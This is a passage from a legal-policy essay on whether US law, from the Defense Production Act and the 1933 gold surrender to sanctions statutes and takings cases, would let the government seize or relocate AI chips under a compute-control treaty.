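In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to drop those limits or face an order under the DPA.

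Rozenshtein distinguished two demands that Hegseth might have had in mind. If the Pentagon wanted Claude as it stood, without the contractual limits, it could call this an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic could reply that it offered no such product to anyone. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain the model and remove its safety restrictions, that would look much more like a demand for a new product, and the Pentagon's legal case would be weaker. The same distinction applies to the orders a chip owner might receive. Computing time on new conditions is an existing product, but the owner has never offered the accelerators themselves for sale.

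Anthropic did not accept the terms. The administration then dropped the idea of compulsion, so no judge ruled on the DPA. Instead, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it was hard to call a company a supply-chain risk while claiming that its technology was essential to national defense. He had also suggested that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior, but the threat did not change Anthropic's.

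In a second episode, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, on November 12, and the board reinstated him on November 23. The Washington Post then reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA as leverage to bring Huang back. One person familiar with the talks said the government could have forced Nvidia to shift more production to military projects, according to the Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*. It is unclear whether the idea reached Trump, and a person close to the board said its members did not see the talks as a threat. A Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened", according to the Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*.

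Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the law did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts, and that export controls would work better. The reported plan concerned chips that Nvidia had not yet made. Ordering Nvidia to fill military orders first would be a normal use of section 101 if the military wanted the chips. An order meant to punish a board would be much harder to justify as promoting national defense.

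The administration's formal uses of the Act in 2026 were milder. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* describes five determinations Trump issued in April, which opened the way to loans, purchases and other incentives for energy projects. CBS News's *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June, as a war against Iran depleted missile stocks, he invoked the section on voluntary agreements so that munitions makers could work together on supply problems. Neither measure required companies to do anything.

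### H.R. 7688 and the December sunset

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), a House bill, would narrow Title I. Its sponsors introduced it on February 25, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, and the House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April. As of mid-August, the Senate had no companion bill.

H.R. 7688 would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to consider an order necessary. It would raise the maximum fine tenfold, to $100,000. It would also let the president control the general civilian distribution of a material only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Such control could last up to a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

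The Congressional Research Service describes the emergency condition as a limit on all use of Title I, but the bill places it in section 101(b), which concerns only general distribution in the civilian market. An order to the example firm alone could therefore still go ahead without an emergency. For a nationwide chip program, the eighteen-month limit would matter more than the emergency condition, because the president can declare an emergency himself. Eighteen months is far too short for a treaty meant to last until researchers know how to build superhuman AI safely.

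The Act's expiry date is a more immediate problem. Congress set one in 1950 and has extended it dozens of times, recently for a few months at a time. The main powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived them that November through January 30, 2026. In December it extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's February 2026 update of *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A stopgap spending law then moved the date to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

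The DPA's sunset therefore stands at December 11, 2026. In early December the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap that would run until March 31, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Sections 101 to 103 will lapse again unless Congress extends the DPA, in that stopgap or elsewhere. H.R. 7688 would extend it to September 30, 2031.

A few provisions have no expiry date, including the protection from damages in section 707. The inspection power in section 705 lasts for two years after the Act ends, so the government could still ask the example firm where its chips are after losing the power to tell the firm what to do with them.

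### Standby powers to take plants and equipment

Outside the DPA, Congress has left several older seizure powers in force. Each applies under its own conditions, only some of which involve war or the threat of war.

| Power | Trigger | What the president may do |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 | A company fails to fill a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program | Take over the plant, mine or other facility and run it |
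| Industrial mobilization provision in the military code | War, or the imminent threat of it, and a company's refusal to fill a defense order | Take over a plant that can make arms or other needed supplies |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | For wire communications, a proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States; for radio, other national emergencies too | Close a station, remove its equipment, or let a government department use it |
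| Ship requisition law | A proclaimed national emergency, or a proclamation that national defense requires it | Requisition American-owned ships or their use |

Section 18 is the power that Truman did not use in 1952. It carries heavier penalties than the DPA, with up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine, and the government must pay fair and just compensation for a plant it takes. The example firm would be an unlikely target because the section is aimed at facilities that produce articles or materials, and the firm produces neither. A chip factory fits the wording much better, but its owner can avoid a seizure by filling the order. A seizure would let the president run the factory, but not shut it down or take chips it sold years ago.

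The Communications Act comes closer to authorizing relocation than anything in the DPA. Once a president has proclaimed a state or threat of war, section 706(d) lets him close any facility for wire communication and order "the removal therefrom of its apparatus and equipment". Congress wrote those words with telephone exchanges and telegraph offices in mind, but the Act defines wire communication broadly, to include the apparatus and services incidental to sending signals by cable. A data center's routers and switches probably qualify. The government would have to argue that the accelerators are also incidental to sending signals, but the firm's customers would say that they pay for the computing and use the cables to reach it.

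Section 706 also requires that owners be paid just compensation when the government uses or controls a facility. The president determines the amount and certifies it to Congress, which must then appropriate the money. An owner who considers the amount too low can take 75% of it and sue for the rest. Because the payment clause refers to use or control, the owner of equipment that the government removed and left idle might have to go to court to get anything. The wire powers expire no later than six months after the state or threat of war ends. A president who had just signed a chip agreement with China could hardly proclaim a threat of war with China to carry it out, and powers based on a threat from another country would still expire after that threat ended.

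## The 1933 order to surrender gold

The surviving emergency statutes give the government little power over installed chips, so collecting them would probably require a new law. Congress passed such a law for gold in March 1933. Within a year, federal officials had required owners to hand over nearly all gold coins, gold bullion and gold certificates, which were paper money that the Treasury promised to redeem in gold coin. The owners received ordinary dollars in return. The gold surrender is probably the closest American precedent for a nationwide peacetime order to give up a valuable good.

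### From the bank holiday to the Gold Reserve Act

At the start of 1933, the Federal Reserve had to hold gold worth 40% of the currency it issued and to exchange dollars for gold at $20.67 an ounce. During that winter's banking panic, Americans and foreign investors withdrew gold until the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could no longer meet its commitment to exchange dollars for gold, according to Richardson, Komai and Gou in *Roosevelt's Gold Program*.

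On March 6, his third day in office, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks and barred them from paying out gold. Holzer (2009), a critic of the program, writes that the proclamation cited "unwarranted" withdrawals for hoarding and speculation abroad. Roosevelt relied on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (TWEA), a wartime law that was still in force (The Jackson List, *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court*, 2025). This was a weak legal basis because the country was at peace.

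Congress strengthened the government's legal authority over gold with the Emergency Banking Act of March 9, 1933. Section 1 approved everything that the President and the Treasury Secretary had done since March 4 under section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act. Section 2 extended section 5(b) from wartime to "any other period of national emergency declared by the President" and let him "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" the hoarding and export of gold. Section 3 added section 11(n) to the Federal Reserve Act, which let the Treasury Secretary require anyone to deliver gold to the Treasury when he judged it necessary to protect the currency.

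Congress gave Roosevelt express authority by statute within three days, whereas Truman had none in 1952. Roosevelt would therefore have been in the strongest of the three positions that Justice Jackson later described.

On April 5 Roosevelt signed *Executive Order 6102* (1933), which required owners to deliver their gold by May 1. On April 20 he tightened the embargo on gold exports and let the dollar fall against other currencies to raise American prices, especially for farm products. His order of August 28 replaced the April one. It required anyone who owned or held gold to report it to the Treasury under oath, and forbade anyone to keep it for more than 30 days without a licence. In December the Treasury issued its own surrender order, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent to banks as *Order of the Secretary of the Treasury* (1933).

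The Gold Reserve Act, which became law on January 30, 1934, gave the United States title to all the Federal Reserve's gold in return for dollar credits at the Treasury. The next day Roosevelt raised the official price of gold to $35 an ounce, which cut the dollar to about 59% of its former weight in gold.

### What owners had to hand over

| Term | Executive Order 6102, April 1933 | Treasury order, December 1933 |
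|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Roosevelt | Acting Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, with Roosevelt's approval |
| Legal basis | TWEA, section 5(b) | Federal Reserve Act, section 11(n) |
| Where to deliver | A Federal Reserve Bank or any bank in the Federal Reserve System | The same banks, which held the gold for the Treasurer |
| Deadline | May 1, 1933 | Immediately |
| What owners could keep | Gold for industry, professions or art; up to $100 per person in coin and certificates; rare coins; licensed gold; gold held for foreign governments and central banks | Licensed bullion; most rare coins; up to $100 of scrap gold; gold already made into products; some gold in overseas territories |
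| Penalty | A fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both | Twice the value of the gold withheld |

Under both orders, owners received the face value of their coins and certificates in other currency, and $20.67 an ounce for bullion. The government also covered reasonable transport and insurance costs. Under the April order, owners facing extraordinary hardship could ask the Treasury Secretary for more time.

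The December order had no deadline until January 15, 1934, when Morgenthau set one of midnight on January 17. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Order of the Secretary of the Treasury* (1934), officials could withhold some or all of the payment for gold that arrived later and apply the withheld amount to the penalty. By then the market price was about $33 an ounce, so an owner who obeyed gave up more than a third of what the gold would have sold for abroad.

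### How much gold came in

Friedman and Schwartz (1963), in *New Deal Changes*, a chapter of their monetary history of the United States, used Federal Reserve statistics to estimate compliance. At the end of February 1933, $571 million in gold coin and $649 million in gold certificates were outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Banks. By the end of January 1934, those figures had fallen to $287 million and $178 million. Owners had surrendered about 62% of the total but only half of the coin.

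Most of that coin came in before Roosevelt ordered anyone to surrender it. The amount outstanding had fallen to $367 million by the end of March, and it fell by another $32 million in April and $48 million over the following nine months. Time's *Gold Indictment No. 1* gives a higher starting figure of $1.4 billion in gold on March 9, and reports that owners turned in more than a third of it over the next 30 days. Some owners probably feared the new law, while others may have trusted the banks again once they reopened. The totals don't show how much each motive contributed.

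The Federal Reserve dropped the remaining $287 million in coin from its statistics. It assumed that most of it had been lost, destroyed or exported without a record, or was in coin collections. Friedman and Schwartz tested this assumption in three steps:

1. For losses, they borrowed the rate at which banknotes issued by national banks disappeared, roughly $1 per $1,000 a year. Applied to the average stock of gold coin from 1907 to 1933, this gave $12.7 million.
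2. For unrecorded exports, they took the money that immigrants sent home and travelers spent abroad, and applied a ratio from 1873–1900. This gave $80 million, which they thought might be too high.
3. They added the coin that owners turned in between June 1934 and June 1960, which came to less than $12 million.

Together, these account for at most about $105 million, so Friedman and Schwartz concluded that private owners had illegally kept most of the $287 million. The unexplained $182 million is nearly a third of the coin in circulation before the orders. The amount kept illegally may have been somewhat smaller, because the calculation does not separately deduct the rare coins that collectors could lawfully keep.

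### The Campbell prosecution

Frederick Barber Campbell, a New York lawyer, kept 27 gold bars in a vault at Chase National Bank. Time magazine valued them at $135,000 at the old official price and estimated his paper profit from the rise in gold at $65,000. On September 16, 1933, two days before gold reports were due, Campbell demanded his bars. The bank refused and reported the bars to the government itself. Campbell sued the bank, and two days later a federal grand jury indicted him for failing to report his gold. A new indictment in October added a charge of keeping it without a licence.

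On November 16, 1933, Judge John Woolsey held in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York* that Congress had the power to pass the gold provisions of the Emergency Banking Act. The Constitution lets Congress coin money and regulate its value, and privately held bullion affects that value even before it is coined. Congress could therefore require owners to report their gold, ban hoarding, and authorize the government to take the gold for just compensation.

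But Woolsey dismissed the charge of keeping the gold. The August order forbade owners to keep any legal interest in their bullion, so it amounted to a requisition. Congress had given the power to requisition gold to the Treasury Secretary, who had not used it. The President could only regulate or prohibit conduct such as hoarding. Woolsey considered the April order invalid for the same reason, although owners had been delivering gold under it for months.

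The defect mattered because, as Justice Douglas later pointed out in the steel case, the government need not pay for a taking that Congress has not authorized. Woolsey cited a Supreme Court case about an army general in Alaska who occupied a company's mining claim in 1900 to build an army post. The Court held that the government owed nothing for the months before the Secretary of War, who had the power to take the land, approved the general's action. A gold owner who obeyed Roosevelt's order would therefore lose the gold with no enforceable right to payment, and one who refused risked ten years in prison, an arrangement Woolsey called "confiscatory".

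The charge of failing to report survived, because section 5(b) expressly let the President demand information. Campbell objected that a report would have incriminated him, since he had already broken the April order. Woolsey answered that Campbell should have filed the report and raised the objection on the form. Campbell's civil suits against the bank and the prosecutor also failed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeals.

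The Treasury fixed the defect with the December order, six weeks after the ruling. Morgenthau signed it, cited the power Congress had given his office, and declared that in his own judgment the surrender was necessary to protect the currency. But the order did not make older charges valid. When prosecutors brought similar charges against other owners, the court in *United States v. Driscoll* (1935) had to consider the same objection.

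### The Gold Clause Cases

Many bonds and private contracts contained a gold clause, which entitled the creditor to payment in gold or its equivalent in currency. If debtors had honored these clauses after the price of gold rose to $35 an ounce, they would have paid about 69% more dollars. Congress cancelled the clauses on June 5, 1933, and creditors sued.

On February 18, 1935, the Supreme Court effectively ruled for the government, five to four. It upheld the cancellation of gold clauses in private, state and city obligations. In *Perry v. United States*, the Court held that Congress could not cancel the promise in the federal government's own bonds, but it awarded nothing extra to the bondholder, who wanted $16,931.25 for a $10,000 bond. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes found that he had not shown any loss of purchasing power, so paying him more would be "an unjustified enrichment".

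*Nortz v. United States* (1935) came closest to deciding what the government owed for gold it had forced people to surrender. Nortz held gold certificates with a face value of $106,300. On January 17, 1934, he asked the Treasury to redeem them in gold coin. The Treasury refused, and he handed them over under protest for the same amount in ordinary currency. He claimed the gold was worth $170,634.07 and sued for the difference. He conceded that Congress could take his gold and disputed only how much the government had to pay.

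The Court held that Nortz had suffered no actual loss. Gold certificates were money, so they entitled him to a number of dollars, not a weight of metal. If the Treasury had given him gold coin, he would have had to surrender it at once for the same number of paper dollars. He could not lawfully have exported it or sold it at the world price. The Court also measured any loss on the day he surrendered the certificates, two weeks before Roosevelt reduced the dollar's gold content. The Court of Claims, where Nortz had sued, could not hear a case for nominal damages alone.

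Because Nortz had no loss to recover, the Court did not decide whether the compulsory delivery was a taking under the Fifth Amendment. Justice James McReynolds, dissenting for four justices in the *Gold Clause Cases*, wrote that the measures would bring about "confiscation of property rights".

Nortz's lawyers raised a good objection to the Court's reasoning about price. The government had commandeered the entire output of many factories during the First World War, and the lawyers asked whether it could have set its own price for those goods by forbidding the owners to sell to anyone else. The Court did not discuss the comparison. It relied on the special nature of gold coin, which Congress could restrict because it was legal tender.

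### Applying the precedent to chips

The gold program supports the case for a chip surrender law. Congress passed the statute within three days of the President's proclamation. Executive Order 6102 gave owners only 26 days to deliver their gold, compared with the 120 days that MIRI's draft treaty allows for consolidating chips. Banks paid owners on delivery, and many people complied before any court had confirmed that the order was valid.

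The government can take property whether or not it resembles money. Woolsey noted that the government had already taken coal, a bridge and shipbuilding contracts, and that it could take "all kinds of property" if it paid just compensation. It did not have to pay before taking possession. Congress could use its power over commerce to take the example firm's accelerators in the same way.

Chips would be harder to price than gold. One ounce of pure gold is the same as any other, and the government had set a price of $20.67 for it long before the crisis. The price of a used accelerator depends on its model, age and condition, and falls quickly as new models come out. Congress could publish a price list, but the example firm could ask a court to award more, since judges have the final say on just compensation. In Nortz's case the government argued that Congress could fix the payment because both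 the thing taken and the thing given were money, but it could not make that argument for chips.

A government might instead try to use the Court's reasoning on actual loss. It could ban private sales of AI chips, later take the example firm's accelerators, and claim they were worth little because the firm could not lawfully sell them. That argument should fail if courts confine *Nortz* to money, as its language suggests. The later decisions on payment for goods are a better guide to what the firm would receive.

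Buying the gold also largely paid for itself. The Federal Reserve bought it with currency, which the government had the power to issue, and the Treasury gained nearly $3 billion on paper when Roosevelt raised the price of gold. Chips lose value, and the government could not recover their cost by declaring them worth more. Congress would have to appropriate $3 billion to pay the example firm alone.

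Collecting the chips would also be harder. Owners could take their gold to thousands of member banks, which had vaults, clerks and accounts with the Federal Reserve. Much of the gold was already in those vaults, so the government often had only to change who owned it. A surrender order could likewise transfer title to chips in a large data center that inspectors can monitor, while the operator kept the machines running. For chips in offices and university laboratories, the government would still need trucks and technicians to move them, and a site with enough power and cooling to run them.

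The August 1933 order required both gold owners and anyone holding gold for them to file reports, which is why the government learned about Campbell's bars from Chase. A statute creating a chip register could likewise require reports from both cloud companies and the landlords whose buildings house their servers, so that officials could compare the two lists and look into any differences.

A treaty might fail if chip owners complied at the same rate as gold owners. Roosevelt's gold policy could succeed even if some families kept coins at home, but a hidden third of all AI chips could train a very capable model. Large stocks of chips should be easier to find than coins, because a few companies own most chips and large clusters use a lot of electricity. Small clusters would be easier to hide, and a ban would probably raise the black-market price of chips, giving owners a reason to keep them.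 Gold owners had a similar incentive when the government paid $20.67 an ounce for gold worth $33. Paying owners a premium for surrendering chips early would reduce that incentive but cost more.

Under Woolsey's distinction between regulation and requisition, a statute that let the president "regulate" chips would probably let him require reports and license their use. He might also be able to order the example firm to keep its chips only at approved sites, since the firm would still own them. A surrender order would need an express power to requisition, and a destruction order would need a clear power to destroy.

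The order would also have to come from the official named in the statute. If Congress gave the power to the Commerce Secretary, but the treaty's Coalition Technical Body ordered the firm to hand over its chips, the firm could lose them and have no claim against the United States. The simplest remedy is for the Secretary to issue every order, including those that carry out the Technical Body's decisions.

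A president could not use the 1933 statutes to requisition or relocate AI chips today. Congress removed peacetime emergencies from the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1977, and the Treasury Secretary's power in section 11(n) of the Federal Reserve Act covers only gold. A new statute could last a long time, however. The restrictions on private gold ownership lasted four decades after the banking crisis, until Congress lifted them in the 1970s.

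## Freezing and confiscating foreign-owned property under sanctions law

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) in October 1917 to deal with the property of wartime enemies, though Roosevelt later used it against American gold owners. Modern US sanctions law grew out of the act. A president can fairly easily freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest, but vesting that property, or taking title to it, normally requires a war, an attack or a special statute.

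### The Alien Property Custodian

TWEA defined an enemy by location more than by nationality. As Casey, Rennack and Elsea explain in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024), the definition covered any person or company resident in enemy territory or doing business there. Anyone in the United States who held an enemy's property had to report it to a new official, the Alien Property Custodian, and hand it over on demand.

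At first the Custodian held the property much as a trustee would. In March 1918 Congress let him sell it as if he owned it. That December he auctioned the American business of Bayer, the German maker of aspirin, for about $5.3 million. He also sold several thousand German patents to an American foundation for less than $300,000, and the Supreme Court upheld that sale in 1926. An owner who denied being an enemy could sue for the property's return, but only after the Custodian had taken it. The Court allowed seizure before a lawsuit in *Stoehr v. Wallace* (1921) because Congress had provided a way to correct mistaken seizures.

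In 1928 Congress agreed to return 80% of the seized property to its German owners and held back the rest while Germany paid American war claims. When Germany fell behind, Congress stopped the returns, and a German bank sued for its remaining share. In *Cummings v. Deutsche Bank* (1937) the Supreme Court ruled against the bank, reasoning that the seizure had ended the enemy owners' rights and that anything Congress gave back was a favor.

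Owners did worse after the Second World War. In December 1941 Congress had extended the vesting power to the property of any foreign country or foreign national. In 1948 it barred most returns of vested property to German and Japanese owners and used the proceeds to pay Americans who had suffered losses in the war.

The Custodian often took a company's shares instead of its machines, as he did with Bayer. The government could do the same with a data center, taking a foreign parent's shares in its American subsidiary to gain control of the chips without disconnecting them.

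### Owners from friendly countries

The government also took property from foreigners who were not enemies. In 1917 it requisitioned the contracts for two ships that an American yard was building for the Russian Volunteer Fleet, a Russian shipping company. The company sued because it thought the compensation the government offered was too low. By then the Bolsheviks ruled Russia, and the United States did not recognize their government.

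In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the company was an "alien friend" and that the Fifth Amendment entitled it to just compensation, whether or not the United States recognized the Soviet government or Russia would have paid an American in the same position. In 1947 the Court applied the principle to vesting, and assumed that the United States would compensate any friendly foreigner whose property the Custodian had taken.

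An alien friend is a national of a country with which the United States is not at war. A private Chinese company would therefore qualify today, even if relations between the two governments are poor. A foreign government has a weaker claim to constitutional protection, because a federal appeals court held in 2002 that a foreign state is not a "person" whom the Due Process Clause protects. The Takings Clause does not use the word "person", so it is less clear whether that clause protects a foreign state's own property.

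### What Congress divided in 1977

After 1933, presidents used TWEA for more than its original wartime purpose. Casey and colleagues write that later presidents relied on Truman's 1950 emergency over Korea to impose sanctions on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia, and that Lyndon Johnson used it to limit American companies' investment abroad. By the mid-1970s a Senate committee had counted four national emergencies still in effect, the oldest from 1933.

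Congress responded in 1977 by splitting the powers between two statutes. TWEA kept the vesting power but again applied only in time of war. Congress passed the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), or IEEPA, for other emergencies. It let the president control foreign-owned property but left out the power to vest it. In *IEEPA Authorizes Asset Freezing, Not Seizing* (2025), law professor Paul Stephan reads TWEA's wartime condition as requiring a declared war, and the United States has not declared one since the 1940s.

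To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may then act on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The powers in Section 203 include the power to "regulate", "direct and compel", "nullify" and "prohibit" activities such as the use, transfer and transportation of that property.

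Several other provisions would help a government collect chips. Officials can demand sworn reports about foreign-owned property, which they could use to build a register of it. Anyone who complies in good faith with an order is protected from lawsuits, so a landlord could safely let officials remove a tenant's servers. The civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, which is far more than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

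IEEPA also imposes few limits on duration. A president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can end one against his wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. Casey and colleagues counted 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024, 39 of which were still in effect. The first, over Iran, dates from 1979.

### Armed hostilities, Iraq and Russia

Congress has since added two narrow powers to confiscate. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it amended IEEPA to let the president take title to foreign property when the United States is "engaged in armed hostilities" or has suffered an attack by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The president must determine that the owner planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack.

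George W. Bush used the clause in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. In an order available on GovInfo, he found that the United States and Iraq were engaged in armed hostilities and confiscated about $1.7 billion that the Iraqi state held in American banks. The United States had frozen the money in 1990, which prevented Iraq from using it but left Iraq with title until the confiscation.

The same issue arose in 2022, when the Biden administration froze several billion dollars that Russia's central bank kept in the United States and some members of Congress wanted to give the money to Ukraine. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, argued that the president's power under IEEPA to "direct and compel" a "transfer" already allowed this. According to the Brookings page *IEEPA and its limits*, Congress explicitly left vesting (taking ownership of property) out of the statute,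 but lawyers have recently debated whether the power exists anyway.

Stephan was among those who told Congress that IEEPA did not authorize the president to confiscate frozen Russian state assets. The Biden administration never confiscated them under IEEPA, and in 2024 Congress passed the REPO Act, which authorized the president to confiscate Russian state assets for Ukraine's benefit. Neither Biden nor Trump had used that authority by September 2025. Stephan argues that Congress would have had no reason to grant confiscation powers in 2001 and 2024 if IEEPA already contained them. That is persuasive, although Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

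### Why a freeze is not a taking

Courts have consistently refused to treat a freeze as a taking. After the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Muslim charity in Texas, a federal judge held in 2002 that a freeze was a temporary deprivation that did not vest the property in the government. Stephan notes that officials can lift a freeze whenever they choose, but would need new authority from Congress to return money that the government had lawfully acquired.

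Courts also expect anyone who deals across borders to accept some risk from foreign policy. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), a Cypriot executive whom the Treasury had linked to the Libyan government held options to buy shares in an American oil company. The Treasury refused him a licence to exercise them, and they expired worthless. The appeals court still found no taking.

This reasoning is weaker when a freeze has no realistic end. Parts of the Iranian freeze have lasted since 1979, which is hard to call temporary. Frozen money can earn interest and still be worth something to an owner who recovers it decades later. Accelerators lose value so quickly that a five-year freeze would cost their owner nearly as much as a surrender order. *Paradissiotis* suggests that loss of value alone would not win the case. The owner would have a stronger claim if the government had also taken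 physical control of the chips.

A chip owner could argue that a freeze had become a physical taking if officials moved the frozen machines to a government site. Freezes usually leave property where it is, typically in a bank, and restrict what people may do with it. A government that moves the property and controls access to it comes much closer to a physical taking. The Trump administration has recently held foreign property without claiming to own it. The White House's *Executive Order 14373* (2026) invokes IEEPA to protect Venezuelan oil revenue from creditors, and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the money as "sovereign property of Venezuela held in U.S. custody". An administration might describe relocated chips in similar terms, but a private owner could ask a court to disregard that description.

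Owners have other constitutional protections even where no taking has occurred. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon. In 2014 another appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company that a president had ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site. The court held that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. But these cases took years, and IEEPA lets the government show a judge classified evidence without the owner present.

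### *Learning Resources* and the meaning of "regulate"

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then relied on the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property to impose duties of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point.

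Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax, and that the government could not identify any statute in which it did. He treated each of the nine verbs as authorizing "a distinct action". If "regulate" were as broad as the dissenters thought, he wrote, the other eight would be "wasted ink". Congress had always named tariffs or duties when it delegated the power to impose them, and had limited their size or duration or required an investigation first.

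The same reasoning applies well to confiscation. Congress used the word "vest" in 1941 and the words "confiscate" and "vest" in 2001, so a court would probably hesitate to read a power to take title into the word "regulate". Justice Elena Kagan, concurring, quoted a 1977 Senate report that described IEEPA as granting a power "to control or freeze" property transactions. However, the Court did not decide whether "regulate" includes taking title, and it expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

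The government would not need the word "regulate" to move foreign-owned goods. Kagan observed that the statute's nine verbs and eleven activities combine into 99 possible actions, and one of them is to "direct and compel" the "transportation" of property. That closely fits an order to truck a foreign company's accelerators to a monitored site. Prohibiting "use" would cover an order to switch them off. Supporters of Tribe's view could point out that the government may also compel a "transfer". The best precedent for such a transfer is *Dames & Moore*, but the transfer in that case carried out a settlement with Iran, which owned the assets, and Roberts described the decision as "exceedingly narrow". None of the nine verbs suits an order to destroy hardware, since "nullify" and "void" fit legal rights better than physical goods.

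**The major questions argument**, that such a large power needs clear authorization from Congress, is less certain. Roberts applied the doctrine to the tariffs, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, expects the decision to affect delegated power well beyond trade but considers the doctrine's future unsettled.

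Roberts's reasoning on the major questions doctrine could help both sides of a chip dispute. He rejected any exception for emergency statutes and found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years. No president has used it to collect computers either. He also gave weight to the sums at stake, including the nearly $50 billion involved in an earlier case about evictions, which would equal the value of about 1.7 million chips at $30,000 each. But he rejected a foreign-affairs exception because only Congress can impose peacetime tariffs, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign relations. A government moving foreign-owned chips under a treaty would argue that the president shares power over foreign relations. That argument would be weaker for a surrender order, because compensation would require money from Congress, and Roberts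 was most protective of Congress's control over taxing and spending.

### Three owners of chips in the United States

Suppose a Chinese-controlled company keeps 10,000 accelerators, worth $300 million, in a Virginia data center. Under IEEPA, a president could demand an inventory, ban the use of the chips and probably order their relocation. He could do so even if an American subsidiary held the chips, since an appeals court ruled in 2002 that a foreigner's beneficial interest is enough for the law to apply. The president could take title only if hostilities or an attack had occurred and he found that the company had taken part. Whether a cyberattack would count is untested.

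The president would also need to explain what the foreign threat is, which would be awkward if China had just signed the chip treaty. But an emergency does not have to target a state. Barack Obama's 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity allowed the government to freeze the property of individual hackers, and a similar order could cover developers who evade inspection. If China agreed to the relocation, it and the United States might also settle the owners' claims, as the United States and Iran did in 1981.

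The statute also covers property owned by a company from an allied country, such as a Japanese cloud provider, because it refers to any foreign country or national. The government would have difficulty showing how the company's chips relate to a threat from abroad. If it went further and took the chips, the company would be entitled under *Russian Volunteer Fleet* to the same compensation as an American owner. A 1953 treaty between the United States and Japan also requires each country to promptly pay just compensation for property it takes from the other's nationals.

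These laws hardly reach the example firm, which is American and owns its chips outright. The government might argue that foreign shareholders or customers give foreigners "any interest" in the chips. If a few foreign shareholders were enough, nearly every large listed American company would be subject to IEEPA, and the courts would be unlikely to accept that after *Learning Resources*. The argument from foreign customers is better, but it would not let the government move the chips. If a foreign laboratory rented 5,000 of the firm's accelerators, the president could forbid the firm to serve it, but the chips would stay where they were and the firm could rent them to someone else. Casey and colleagues report that, as of early 2024, no president had used IEEPA for a policy that was mainly domestic in effect, although some scholars thought this permissible.

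An IEEPA program would therefore treat identical machines differently depending on who owned them. If a Japanese company and the example firm rented space in the same building, officials could order the Japanese company's servers moved but would have to leave the example firm's running.

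## The raisin case and payment for goods the government takes

If Congress passed a new statute to collect the example firm's accelerators, the dispute would be about payment rather than legal authority. The leading modern case on payment for movable goods is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins. The Supreme Court held, 8–1, that the government must pay when it takes personal property, such as a crop, a car or a computer, just as it must when it takes land.

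### The Hornes' raisins

The Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937 lets the Secretary of Agriculture issue "marketing orders" to keep the markets for certain crops stable. The order for raisins set up a Raisin Administrative Committee, whose members came mostly from the raisin business. In some years the committee required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, free of charge, including 47% in 2002–2003 and 30% in 2003–2004. The committee kept these "reserve raisins" off the open market to raise the price of the rest.

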